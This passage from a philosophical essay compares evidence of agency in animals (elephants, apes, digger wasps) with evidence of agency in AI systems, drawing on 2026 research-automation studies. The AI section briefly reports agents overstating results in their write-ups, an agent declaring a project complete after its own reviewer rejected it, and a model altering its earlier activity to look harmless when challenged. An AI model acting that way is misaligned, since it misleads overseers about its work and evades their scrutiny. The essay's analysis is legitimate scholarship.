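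Kandula's success shows that an elephant can fail with sticks and still solve the problem another way. It is weaker evidence that the trunk explains the failures, because the two females also had a tub to use as a platform, which left their trunks free, and in 28 sessions they reached for the food but never moved the tub. They may have been too old to play with it, or Kandula may have been unusual. Yet the later paper *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* cites this experiment when it lists insightful problem-solving among the abilities of Asian elephants in general. One success out of three shows that the ability is possible in the species, but is little evidence of how common it is.

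Whether Kandula had an insight depends on the definition. He could already push things and stand on things, but pushing something in order to stand on it was new. *The irreconcilability of insight* collects rival definitions, including one that defines insight as the spontaneous joining of behaviours an animal has already learned. Kandula would count under that definition, and so would Robert Epstein's pigeons, which had learned separately to push a box and to climb on one before they combined the two. Agency is easier to judge. Kandula's behaviour was goal-directed, whether or not he had an "aha!" moment, because he reached the same end from different starting points and with different objects, and changed his method when one failed.

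### What apes know about what others know

In 1978 the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to others. By 2013 researchers had argued about this for decades, but they largely agreed that chimpanzees took account of what a rival could see when competing for food, and mostly failed to do the same with a partner when they had to cooperate.

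Some researchers, including Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, thought success in competition was good evidence of at least part of a theory of mind. Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli disagreed, because they thought a real theory of mind requires reasoning about mental states across very different situations. They also thought chimpanzees could succeed through "behaviour-reading", which means reacting to where a rival's face and body are pointing without any idea that the rival sees things.

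Buckner argues that the first of these disagreements is over what "theory of mind" means. Nobody reads minds perfectly, so someone has to decide how reliably, and in how many situations, a creature must track what others see or feel. Even unreliable tracking may make sense. A low-ranking chimpanzee that runs away at any hint of anger in a dominant one will often run needlessly, but that does it far less harm than staying put when the anger is real.

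Penn and Povinelli set the standard for theory of mind at what human children can do by about the age of five. Povinelli also conceded that adults do not use this ability in most of their everyday dealings. Buckner therefore accuses the sceptics of anthropofabulation, which means judging animals against an exaggerated view of human abilities. If only this ability counts as a theory of mind, theory of mind explains rather little of human social life.

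Povinelli could fairly reply that we can have an ability we seldom use. Someone who wants to know what makes humans unusual has good reason to study our best performances, and Buckner agrees. But that reply does not refute researchers who meant something more modest when they said that chimpanzees have a theory of mind. The two sides are asking different questions, which Boyle thinks often happens when scientists disagree about whether animals share a human capacity.

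Behaviour-reading is a separate challenge, and more experiments could help to answer it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, Tomasello and Call complained that defenders of behaviour-reading need a new rule for each new result, whereas a theory of mind explains all the results together. This is a good reason to prefer the theory-of-mind explanation, though chimpanzees might rely on a large and untidy collection of rules.

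Evidence has weakened the contrast between competition and cooperation. *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions for cooperators and competitors* (Grueneisen, Duguid and colleagues, 2017) reports that chimpanzees and bonobos made their choices more or less visible depending on whether they were working with a partner or against one. The apes did particularly well when cooperating.

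In earlier studies, chimpanzees also repeatedly failed to find hidden food when a person pointed to it, although human infants can follow helpful pointing by 12 to 14 months. Many researchers concluded that chimpanzees do not understand that someone might be trying to help them. In *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026) suspected that the chimpanzees were busy looking for food and not paying attention to the person.

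They gave nine chimpanzees in a sanctuary a key that would open only one of two boxes. One box held tools for getting at some grapes, and an experimenter squatting halfway between the boxes knew which. The chimpanzees had 12 trials with each kind of help:

| What the experimenter did | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Pointed and looked at the box, called the chimpanzee's name and made food grunts | 73% |
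| Pointed and looked at the box in silence | 53% |
| Looked at the box and made food grunts, without pointing | 46% |

Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. In similar tasks, children of 14 months choose correctly 64% of the time, and children of 18 months 77%. The chimpanzees could evidently use a pointing gesture once something had caught their attention, and anyone who tested them only with silent pointing would have missed this. It is less clear whether they understood that the experimenter wanted to help, because a chimpanzee could learn to go where an arm is pointing without thinking about why someone is pointing.

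Pictures can mislead experimenters in a similar way. Most people readily see Heider and Simmel's moving triangles as agents, so an experimenter might naturally show such shapes to an ape. *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes* found the difference its title describes. A researcher who used only shapes might have concluded that chimpanzees do not recognise agents on a screen.

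### Three bonobos and a helpful partner

Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested cooperation and communication together. A bonobo sat at a table opposite a human partner, with three upturned cups between them, and watched a second person hide food under one of the cups. In practice trials the partner also watched, then uncovered the food, so the bonobo could learn that the partner was helpful.

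In the test trials, a barrier stood between the partner and the cups while the second person hid the food. In some trials, the barrier had a window that let the partner see where the food went. After the second person removed the barrier, the partner spent ten seconds looking over the cups and wondering aloud where the food was, whether or not he had seen it hidden. The bonobo therefore could not tell from his behaviour at that point whether he needed help.

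Three males took part, each with 24 trials in which the partner knew and 24 in which he did not. One was Kanzi, aged 43, who was famous for communicating with people by means of symbols. The bonobos pointed more often, and sooner, when the partner had not seen the food. The statistical model gave this result:

odds of pointing when he knew / odds of pointing when he did not know = 0.29

The odds that a bonobo pointed when his partner knew where the food was were 0.29 times the odds when the partner did not know (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.67). For example, a bonobo that pointed in half the trials with an ignorant partner would point in about 22% of trials with a partner who knew. When the bonobos pointed, they chose the right cup far more often than chance would predict. In a further test, one of them, Nyota, pointed more for an ignorant partner than when nobody was there, which suggests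 that he was not just reaching for the food.

This is the kind of cooperative success that was missing in 2013. But the study ran its 144 trials with only three bonobos, so it is better evidence about those three than about bonobos in general. Catherine Crockford, who studies wild chimpanzees, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three had communicated more with an ignorant onlooker. She called the study valuable but said it would be good to see it repeated with more animals.

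*Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* (Tauzin, 2025) suggests that rewards could explain the result. In the practice trials, the bonobos learned that they would get the food without pointing as long as the partner had watched. The trials with a window were much like practice, so the bonobos may just have carried on as before. Without a window, a partner who had to guess would find the food only a third of the time, which gave the bonobos a reason to point. In an earlier experiment without such practice, Tauzin and other researchers found that human infants adjusted their pointing to what their partner knew, but apes did not.

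Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos learned during the test, but the bonobos could have already formed a habit in practice or over years of living with people. Even so, that habit would have had to depend on the window, because the window was the main difference between the two kinds of trial. So even under Tauzin's explanation, the bonobos noticed whether their partner could see, or at least something that correlated with that.

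Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, raise a subtler doubt about whether a bonobo who points to hidden food thinks his partner doesn't know where it is. Imagine that a witch has chained you up in a dungeon and left the key outside the window. If a stranger walked past, you would bang on the window and point at the key without any idea of what the stranger knew. Similarly, a bonobo might recognise when his partner knows where the food is, but otherwise have no view about the partner's mind and point just in case.

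As evidence that bonobos understand ignorance, Royka and Santos would want to see them predict what an ignorant person will do. For example, a bonobo might be surprised if someone who had not seen food being hidden found it on the first try among 50 hiding places. In *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) accept that their experiment alone cannot rule out Royka and Santos's reading, but they prefer their own because other experiments suggest that apes can track false beliefs.

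The proposed test is fair, and a person could presumably pass it. But the dungeon example also applies to people. If a prisoner can point to a key without thinking about what the stranger knows, we cannot assume that people who point helpfully are always thinking about what others don't know. The prisoner is certainly acting. A bonobo who points so that his partner will look under the right cup is also acting for a purpose, even if he has no concept of ignorance.

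### The wasp that went on checking

For decades, philosophers and cognitive scientists cited a digger wasp called *Sphex* as evidence that insects are automata. The wasp paralyses a cricket and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. According to the usual version, she will do this forty times without ever taking the cricket straight in.

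The writer Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous in his *Scientific American* column in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems clever but is mechanical. He called this the opposite of what we feel ourselves to be. Dennett used the story for some thirty years, partly to ask whether people might be sphexish too. Both took it from Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who had written popular books about the brain.

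Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story back to observations that the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published in 1879. Fabre reported that he had moved one wasp's cricket forty times and that she had inspected the burrow every time. Other wasps in her colony did the same. But in a second colony of the same species, one wasp dragged the cricket straight in after Fabre had moved it two or three times, and her neighbours eventually did so too. The next day, at a third site, the wasps went back to inspect the burrow every time.

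George and Elizabeth Peckham later repeated the test on an American *Sphex*, which also stopped inspecting after several rounds. A popular biology book of 1931 described Fabre's forty trials and the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph. Wooldridge listed that book among his references, but he described only Fabre's trials and left out Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check. The last experiment Keijzer found dates from 1985. The results had been mixed all along, with many wasps no longer inspecting after a few trials.

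The story was supposed to describe how all such wasps behave, but Keijzer's check shows that it is false. This does not prove that wasps think, because a wasp that stops inspecting may have worked out that inspecting is pointless, or her urge to inspect may have worn off.

Each time Fabre moved the cricket, even his most stubborn wasp found it and brought it back to the same place, so she was not very like a machine stuck in a loop. By the definition used for Kandula, this is evidence of goal-directed behaviour. She failed to skip another check of the burrow, which looked unnecessary to Fabre. It is less obviously unnecessary for the wasp, since something might have got into the burrow in the meantime, and Keijzer notes that there are sometimes practical reasons for another visit.

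Other observations suggest that digger wasps are more flexible. *An 'instinct for learning'* recounts how early naturalists watched a *Sphex* walk around her nest and then circle above it in widening flights, apparently learning the surroundings. *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp provides insights* describes a related wasp, *Ammophila pubescens*, that reopens her burrow after two or three days. She brings more caterpillars if the larva is healthy, waits if the egg has not hatched, and abandons the nest if parasites have got in. A wasp may look after as many as nine burrows. She could still be following inherited rules, but her behaviour depends on the state of each nest.

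The story is still repeated despite the correction. *A New, Better BET*, a more recent paper about theories of emotion, quotes Wooldridge's passage at length, including the forty repetitions, though it then refers readers to a detailed analysis. Keijzer suggests that the story survives partly because people can use it for opposite purposes, either to show how different we are from insects or to show that we are machines too. He also thinks it is striking because we automatically sort things into agents and non-agents, and the wasp seems to change from one to the other as we read.

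### Why researchers wanted a rule

The wasp's critics were right that behaviour can look cleverer than it is. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had a dog that could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog had first done this by accident and gradually learned to repeat it. Morgan knew this, but a visitor might have thought that the dog understood latches.

Morgan's 1894 canon forbids explaining an action by a "higher psychical faculty" if one lower on the psychological scale can explain it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he wanted to make the study of animal minds rigorous. Much of the evidence at the time consisted of anecdotes about clever pets, and the canon gave researchers a reason to look for more ordinary explanations before accepting exciting ones.

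Less impressive explanations of animal behaviour have sometimes turned out to be right. The horse Clever Hans got his sums wrong when his questioner did not know the answers, because he was responding to small movements that people made without realising it. Crows drop walnuts on roads, and some observers thought they were using cars as nutcrackers. In 1997 Daniel Cristol and colleagues reported that crows in California were no more likely to drop a nut when a car was coming than when the road was empty. A walnut can crack when it hits the road, so the crows did not need the cars.

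The psychologist Sara Shettleworth has argued that simpler explanations may also fit the apparent insight of crows and some of the evidence for theory of mind in chimpanzees. She also thinks that simple and unconscious processes explain more of human behaviour than we suppose, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The canon is easy to misuse, though. On a strong reading, we should conclude that an animal lacks a higher ability until somebody proves otherwise. On a weaker one, which Buckner prefers, we should stay undecided while both explanations fit the evidence. The strong reading would have led us to say in 2010 that elephants have no insight, when the experiments had shown only that they had not used sticks. Scotto describes anthropodenial as applying the canon to animals but not to people, and indeed few psychologists ask whether a person's behaviour might be only a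 reflex before they credit the person with a belief.

It is also hard to say why the lower explanation should be more likely. Morgan himself warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". The American philosopher Elliott Sober argues that simplicity is a guide to truth only under background assumptions that vary from one problem to the next. If chimpanzees and humans behave alike, for instance, the "higher" explanation might be simpler in evolutionary terms, because both species would have inherited the same ability from a common ancestor rather than each having its own.

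Sober also points out that missing an ability an animal has is as much an error as attributing one it lacks. He advises testing the hypotheses against each other, and Buckner quotes his remark that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". The successes of the simpler explanations support him. Cristol and colleagues, for example, refuted the nutcracker theory by watching crows in a situation where the two explanations predicted different behaviour, not by objecting that the theory was complicated.

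### The same standard for humans and animals

Buckner thinks that good experiments keep us from seeing too much in animals, but that we need something else to keep us from asking too much of them. He takes his remedy from David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that when people and animals share a mental operation, we must explain it the same way in both. Hume complained that philosophers explained the mind by thinking too refined for animals, and even for children and ordinary people.

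Buckner proposes a rule for deciding what an animal must do to show that it has an ability. The requirements should apply fairly to both humans and animals, so they should not depend on speech unless speech is part of the ability. We should be as sceptical about the human evidence as about the animal evidence, and we should set the standard by what people typically do rather than what they do at their best.

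Experimenters have often tested chimpanzees and humans under unequal conditions. In a 2007 review, the primatologist Christophe Boesch pointed out that they had compared captive chimpanzees with people who live freely. The children tested had their parents nearby and dealt with members of their own species, while the apes were tested without their parents and dealt with humans. Such differences can matter a good deal. Povinelli reported in 1996 that his chimpanzees had failed a range of tests about what people can see. In 2008 another group reported that its chimpanzees had passed some of the same tests, and suggested that they had had more experience of working with people than Povinelli's.

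The rule is hard to apply because human abilities change with age. Almost any ape would meet a standard set by six-month-old babies, but none would meet one set by twenty-year-olds. Buckner suggests looking at children who have not yet had much of the learning and culture that an animal could not be given. This is sensible, but people can still choose the age that gives the answer they want.

Judging humans and animals by the same standard also does not guarantee the same explanation for both. A bonobo and a toddler might point for different reasons, just as birds and insects both fly but have wings that evolved separately and differ in structure. Buckner's rule allows for this because it requires the same test for both without assuming the result. The result may sometimes be that we should credit people with less. If habit is enough to explain why a bonobo points, we should at least consider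 whether it is enough to explain why a toddler does.

Sober could say that all this is just part of doing good experiments, and that seems right about the choice of tasks. A test that an elephant fails because it cannot smell the food is a bad test of insight, and a comparison that gives children advantages over apes is a bad comparison. But semantic anthropocentrism remains a problem, because no experiment can settle whether "theory of mind" should mean what apes do in competition or what five-year-olds do everywhere. Researchers have to choose a definition on other grounds, such as how much each one would help them to explain.

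Andrews, in *How to Study Animal Minds* (2020), takes a position between the two. She examined three textbooks and found that they teach students to avoid anthropomorphism, follow Morgan's canon and avoid anthropocentrism. She would drop the first two and rely on ordinary scientific method, as Sober would, but keep the warning against anthropocentrism. There is a practical reason to treat the errors differently. If a psychologist claims that an elephant had an insight, colleagues will probably soon suggest simpler explanations, but if an elephant ignores a stick, this may be taken as a lack of insight unless someone considers how the animal uses its trunk.

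## Judging agency in artificial systems

An AI system can fail a test because the test doesn't suit it, much as the elephants that ignored their sticks did. Millière and Rathkopf, who write about large language models, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of taking every failure as a sign that the system lacks the ability. They use "mechanistic chauvinism" for the mistake of discounting a success because the system reached it by nonhuman means.

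### Failure without inability

Millière and Rathkopf start by distinguishing performance, which is how well a system does on a task, from competence, which is its capacity to do well under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic. Psychologists check for both possibilities, but Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who test language models check almost only for good performance without competence.

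One example dates from 2022 and 2023, and today's models are far more capable. Lakretz and colleagues tested whether language models could make verbs agree with their subjects across nested clauses. In "The key that the men near the door hold is heavy", "is" must agree with "key", although "men" is closer. People did better than the models on the hardest sentences. Andrew Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences. When he reran the tests with a few worked examples before each one, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had faced.

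The rerun removed the original reason for thinking that the models lacked the grammatical ability. It does not show that they handled grammar as people do, and the conditions still differed, since reading a few examples is not the same as training with feedback.

Too little computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to complete a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few internal processing steps, but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. In another case, a network had learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic, but answers it had memorised earlier kept interfering with the method until further training removed them.

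When researchers gave language models letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet, the models did worse than with the ordinary one, and critics concluded that they could not really reason by analogy. Defenders answered that the scrambled version also required counting, which the models of the time did badly. A model's admirers could excuse any failure this way, so we have to test such an excuse by removing the supposed obstacle and seeing whether the result improves, as Lampinen did.

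### Success by other means

Suppose a language model adds numbers correctly by a method that no person uses. Concluding from this that it cannot really add would be mechanistic chauvinism. Millière and Rathkopf think we should ask instead how general the method is. If the model looks up answers in a huge stored table of sums, it will fail on a sum that is not in the table, and we would be right to say that it cannot add. If its method works for new sums, it does not matter that people add differently. Mechanistic chauvinism is a mistake about how a system does something, whereas what Buckner calls anthropofabulation is an exaggeration of what people can do.

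When a system uses an unfamiliar method, that is a reason to run more tests. Researchers can also look inside the model. However, they may find a pattern that looks meaningful but has very little effect on what the model does.

### From ability to agency

Millière and Rathkopf write about cognition, but cognitive ability is not enough for agency. A pocket calculator adds better than people do, yet it does not act. To extend their argument to agency, we have to ask whether the system has a goal and keeps working towards it when something gets in its way. We also have to ask how much of the work the system does itself, because a person who corrects it at every step may be supplying the persistence. Those who ground agency in life would add that the system must have something at stake.

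Both biases can also affect how we judge AI systems. A footballer who misses a penalty was still trying to score, and an AI system that fails to reach a goal may still have had one. A system may also pursue a goal by predicting text. But a high score is poor evidence of a goal, since a calculator gives correct answers without trying to. What a system does on the way to its result tells us more about whether it has a goal.

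### A success in 2026

In October 2026 Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared 20 language models with 24 human experts on eight problems in AI research, such as how best to train a small language model. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A second model, the same for everyone, wrote the code and ran it. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialised processor, and the researchers calculated:

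compute multiplier = processor time the best expert needed to reach a score / processor time the model needed to reach it

If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

That measures ability. A smaller experiment on four of the problems gives more evidence about goals. Jaffe and Sherburn normally showed the models how well each attempt had scored on practice data, but here they withheld both the data and the scores, and told the models only that a hidden score existed. The two models they tried, Opus 5.0 and the older Opus 4.5, built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly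 set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the hidden scores poorly. Both models did worse than before, with Opus 5.0's multiplier falling from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, though with only four problems neither fall was statistically significant.

When the models lost their usual means, they found another way to work towards the same end. Kandula did much the same when the researchers took away his cube, and this counted as goal-directed behaviour in an elephant. However, AI researchers routinely set data aside for testing, so the models may have been following a habit learned from text. Researchers could check this by changing the aim halfway through an attempt. A model pursuing the aim should replace the test it had made with one that suits the new aim, while a model following a habit might keep using the old one.

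Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, and the models only decided how to approach them. The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between runs, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

A separate model classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a major component that was new to the published literature. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either. Of those, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% altered a known component. If the absence of new ideas counts against agency in the models, it also counts against agency in the experts.

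### Failures in 2026

In the same month, the research group Epoch AI tested AI agents on a harder problem, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The agents had to come up with a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain.

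This is good evidence that those models could not yet do the work of inventive researchers, but weak evidence about whether they pursued a goal, since people also spend months looking for a better method without finding one. The models were compared with a published human success, and we do not know how many researchers would have found the method in the same conditions. The agents' write-ups also overstated their results. This is more relevant to the question of goals, because an agent that is trying to find a better method should want to know when it has failed. From the write-ups alone, we cannot tell whether the agents were aiming at a report that looked successful or had picked up the tone of published papers, which mostly report successes.

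*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a similar failure. Agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. According to the trade publication R&D World, one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own automated reviewer had rejected the work again. The other spent its entire $3,000 budget in a little over two of the six days.

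Those details are stronger evidence against sustained pursuit of a goal than the grades are, because they concern how the agents used their means. The researchers also checked for auxiliary oversight. Before the experiment, two-thirds of the coauthors they surveyed had said that the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and memory, might explain a failure. So they repeated one of the runs on a different scaffold, and nearly all the same failures recurred. With only two projects, we can't say how common such failures are, but we can no longer attribute them to that one scaffold.

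Some tests use humans as the standard. In Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026), a model judges pairs of proposals for AI safety research and scores a point when it agrees with experienced researchers. The researchers' estimated agreement with one another was 77%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 60%. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose a point whenever it was right and they were wrong. That may be acceptable if the aim is to build an assistant whose judgement researchers will share. Jaffe and Sherburn avoided the problem by scoring what the experiments achieved. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. This result is useful to an employer but is little evidence about agency, since a dog has agency and would also fail to meet the standard.

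### A library that talks

Some philosophers hold that no result of this kind could show that a language model is an agent. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions of minimal agency to systems like ChatGPT and conclude that these systems fail two and meet the third only partly.

A language model is not an individual in the required sense, because it does not produce or maintain itself. People build it, supply the electricity and repair the machines, and nothing the model writes changes the model. It has no norms of its own, because engineers decide what counts as an error during training and its mistakes do not endanger it. Nor is it the source of its activity, since it starts when a prompt arrives and then runs on to the next output. Barandiaran and Almendros call its behaviour "purpose-structured", because it learned from texts that people wrote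 for a purpose, but they deny that it has purposes itself. They suggest thinking of it as a "library-that-talks".

Progress has affected the last of the three conditions most. Barandiaran and Almendros wrote that a model never notices its mistakes unless someone prompts it to, but the models in TasteVal worked for up to 120 hours, reading the results of one experiment and designing the next without a person telling them to continue. Barandiaran and Almendros anticipated some of this, since they accepted that notes, plans and tools make a model more of a source of what it does. They compare such a model with Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on photographs and written instructions to himself. The comparison partly counts against their view, because we have no doubt that Leonard acts. They would reply that Leonard is a living person who has lost one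 ability, whereas a model with notes still has nothing at stake.

The other two conditions are harder for engineers to meet by making models more capable. A data centre does not break down when its models do poor research. This argument is not mechanistic chauvinism, because it concerns whether anything matters to the system, not how the system works. If agency requires self-maintenance, TasteVal is irrelevant. According to Facal, Barandiaran suggested at the Montreal symposium that current AI may be intelligence without agency. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has described the same systems as "agency without intelligence". The two agree about most of what the systems do but differ over what intelligence and agency require.

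### Learning from reward

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that systems that learn by reinforcement meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead may even act for reasons.

A reinforcement learning program adjusts its behaviour so as to increase the total reward it can expect. A common way to calculate the total is:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

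Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 after the third step adds 0.81 to the total. A program can therefore learn to take a step that earns no reward now but leads to reward later.

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that its play improved as its developers removed human input, and that it came up with moves nobody had taught it. They think action and learning belong together. An agent expects something to happen, acts, and revises its expectations if they were wrong. They list seven capacities, from representing the surroundings to working without outside control. They see little reason to deny that even a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout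 of a room has some claim to agency.

Winning and losing make a difference to AlphaZero in training, because a losing move becomes less likely in future. A thermostat does not change in response to its results in this way. Barandiaran and Almendros would object that the engineers chose the reward, and that AlphaZero would have learned to lose just as readily if they had reversed it. Clémence Bergerot's view that such programs have a limited degree of agency falls between these positions. Facal reports that in Montreal she also discussed "empowerment", which measures how much control a system has over its surroundings but not what that control is for.

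Today's language models also go through reinforcement learning, after they have learned to predict text. But their internal settings usually stay fixed once training ends, so a model in use does not learn from reward as AlphaZero did. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a test in which models played a complex board game repeatedly, with little sign that they learned from experience. If a system had to be learning from reward to be an agent, these models would have been agents during training and stopped being agents once deployed. It seems more reasonable to say that training can give a system goals, which it then pursues without further training.

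### Goals from outside

Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre objects that an artificial system's goals are other people's goals. One reply is Jeff Sebo's warning against stricter standards for AI than for humans, since nobody chooses the biology that makes them want food and company, or the upbringing that makes them want to be honest. If a goal is an agent's own only when it has no outside cause, people do not have goals of their own either.

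The reply shows that a goal is not disqualified just because it comes from outside, but there may still be a difference. Chai and Railton give the example of a passenger telling a driverless car where to go. A human taxi driver also gets the destination from the passenger, and she certainly acts when she drives there. But she took the job for her own reasons, and she can refuse a fare or quit. The car can choose the route but not whether to be a taxi. Chai and Railton observe that present AI systems are mostly free to form only sub-goals and plans, whereas animals, including people, also change their ultimate goals. They add that artificial agents need not get their goals from outside.

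Cossette-Lefebvre therefore needs a difference in what a system can do with its goals once it has them. The evidence on this is mixed. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to do one of the eight TasteVal problems, so something besides the assigned task also guided them. Jaffe and Sherburn sensibly treated the refusals as missing data, not failures, because declining a task is different from being unable to do it. Training may have produced the refusals too, but upbringing produces many of our scruples, and we don't usually say that a person who refuses to lie is carrying out her parents' goals.

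AI systems also adopt sub-goals that nobody gave them. Fourie writes that when someone challenged Mythos 5 in the British test with the fake identities, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. He treats this as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which are useful steps towards a goal that someone else has set. The behaviour shows considerable independence in choosing means but little in choosing ends. Assigned goals are therefore a reason to give most AI systems a low score for autonomy, one of Dung's five dimensions, but they don't show that the systems do nothing, since the taxi driver also acts when she drives to a destination that somebody else chose.

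### Which thing is the agent?

So far we have used "the system" for convenience, but it is unclear what the phrase refers to. Barandiaran and Almendros remark that it is hard to say what the system is in ChatGPT. It might be the text moving through the calculations, the calculations themselves, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever the text is about. Even without the hardware, there are at least four candidates for the agent.

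| Candidate | What it is | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | The numbers that training produces, which many computers can use at once | Its tendencies appear in every copy | It does nothing until someone runs it |
| A running copy | One process at work on one task, with its own record of what it has done | It takes the steps and responds to the results | It may last only minutes, and someone could duplicate it halfway |
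| The character | The assistant that users meet, with a name and a manner | People deal with it and recognise it later | A company can put a new model behind the same name, and one model can play many characters |
| A team of copies | Several copies that divide up a job | It can carry out a plan that no single copy has in full | Its members may work at cross purposes |

TasteVal shows how easily we can confuse the candidates for the agent. The multiplier of 2.3 describes Opus 5.5 as a trained model, because it averages separate attempts, six for each problem. But when the scores disappeared, individual copies of the model built the tests, each in its own attempt and without knowing about the others. Every attempt also involved a second model that wrote the code, two more that checked their messages, and another that answered questions about progress. We could count these as the agent's tools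 or as its colleagues. When Opus 4.8 did both the research and the coding, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when the work was divided, so the choice made little difference to the result here.

With people, we rarely have to ask which thing is the agent, because a human being has one body and one continuous life, and the same body carries the memories, the character and the name. Anyone who takes a person as the template will therefore ask whether Claude has goals as if the name obviously picked out one thing, though it could refer to the trained model, a running copy of it or the character. They may then use evidence about one of these to draw conclusions about another. A character can tell a user that it longs to see the sea while nothing in the running copy works towards seeing it. A copy that cheats on one task shows what the trained model can do in some circumstances, but it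 doesn't follow that other copies are cheating or that they share a plan.

The human template is less of a hindrance in biology, where people already ask whether the honeybee or the colony is the agent. Asking the same kind of question could help with AI, and some answers can be tested. If we stop one copy and the others take over its work, this suggests that the team is pursuing the goal. If we give a copy a different name and manner and it continues the same task, the goal does not depend on the character. There may be more than one right answer, since Chai and Railton allow that a group of agents can itself be an agent. What we should study also depends on why we are asking. A developer who wants to predict how next month's copies will behave should study the trained model, while someone investigating a deleted database needs to know what one particular copy did.

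### Reading a mind into the text

Many people think the real danger is that we will see agents where there are none. Facal reports that the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued in Montreal that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce patterns in text. She worried less that AI will become an agent than that people will treat it as if it already were one.

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot much simpler than today's language models. It mostly turned users' remarks back into questions, yet some users credited it with understanding. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare the effect to seeing faces in clouds. They call it "linguistic pareidolia", or perceiving a mind in words because they resemble what a mind would produce. They suggest that grammar also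 encourages it, because the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" puts ChatGPT where we expect a speaker.

In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) argues that people respond to language models as if they were alive, even when they know better, because anything that could hold a conversation during human evolution was a living creature with needs. Our ancestors had no reason to distinguish the ability to converse from being alive, so our brains still treat the first as a sign of the second, although language models converse without needing anything. Macrine predicts that people's responses will depend on how closely a system reproduces the signs of a living speaker, whatever they believe about it. If so, warnings will do little good, and companies should change how chatbots present themselves.

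Experiments have yet to test this hypothesis directly, though it makes a clear prediction. It cannot be a complete explanation, because people also attributed agency to Heider and Simmel's moving triangles, which did not speak. It also explains only why people attribute agency, not whether they are wrong to do so. Someone who responds to a chatbot out of an ancient habit might still be right that it pursues goals.

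We have reason to discount what chatbots say about themselves. People often write sentences like "I want to help you", so a model that learned from their writing would produce such sentences whether or not it had any goal. The sentences therefore provide almost no evidence either way. A system's behaviour when its usual way of working is blocked is better evidence, because it is harder to get right by imitating how people talk about themselves.

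Attributing too much agency to machines can harm people as well as mislead them. According to Facal, the philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel worries that people who can no longer tell humans from machines online may stop treating anyone there as accountable. They would then deny agency to real people because they had met too many convincing imitations. Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how professionals use AI, warned that making a system explain itself may not help, because explanations can strengthen the impression that it reasons.

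### Who answers for it

In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) suggest that companies may also have an incentive to convince the public that AI models are agents, because this can shift blame from the company and its developers to an opaque neural network. They argue that agency arises in social interactions rather than belonging to an individual, depends on the observer and the legal setting, and cannot be separated from accountability.

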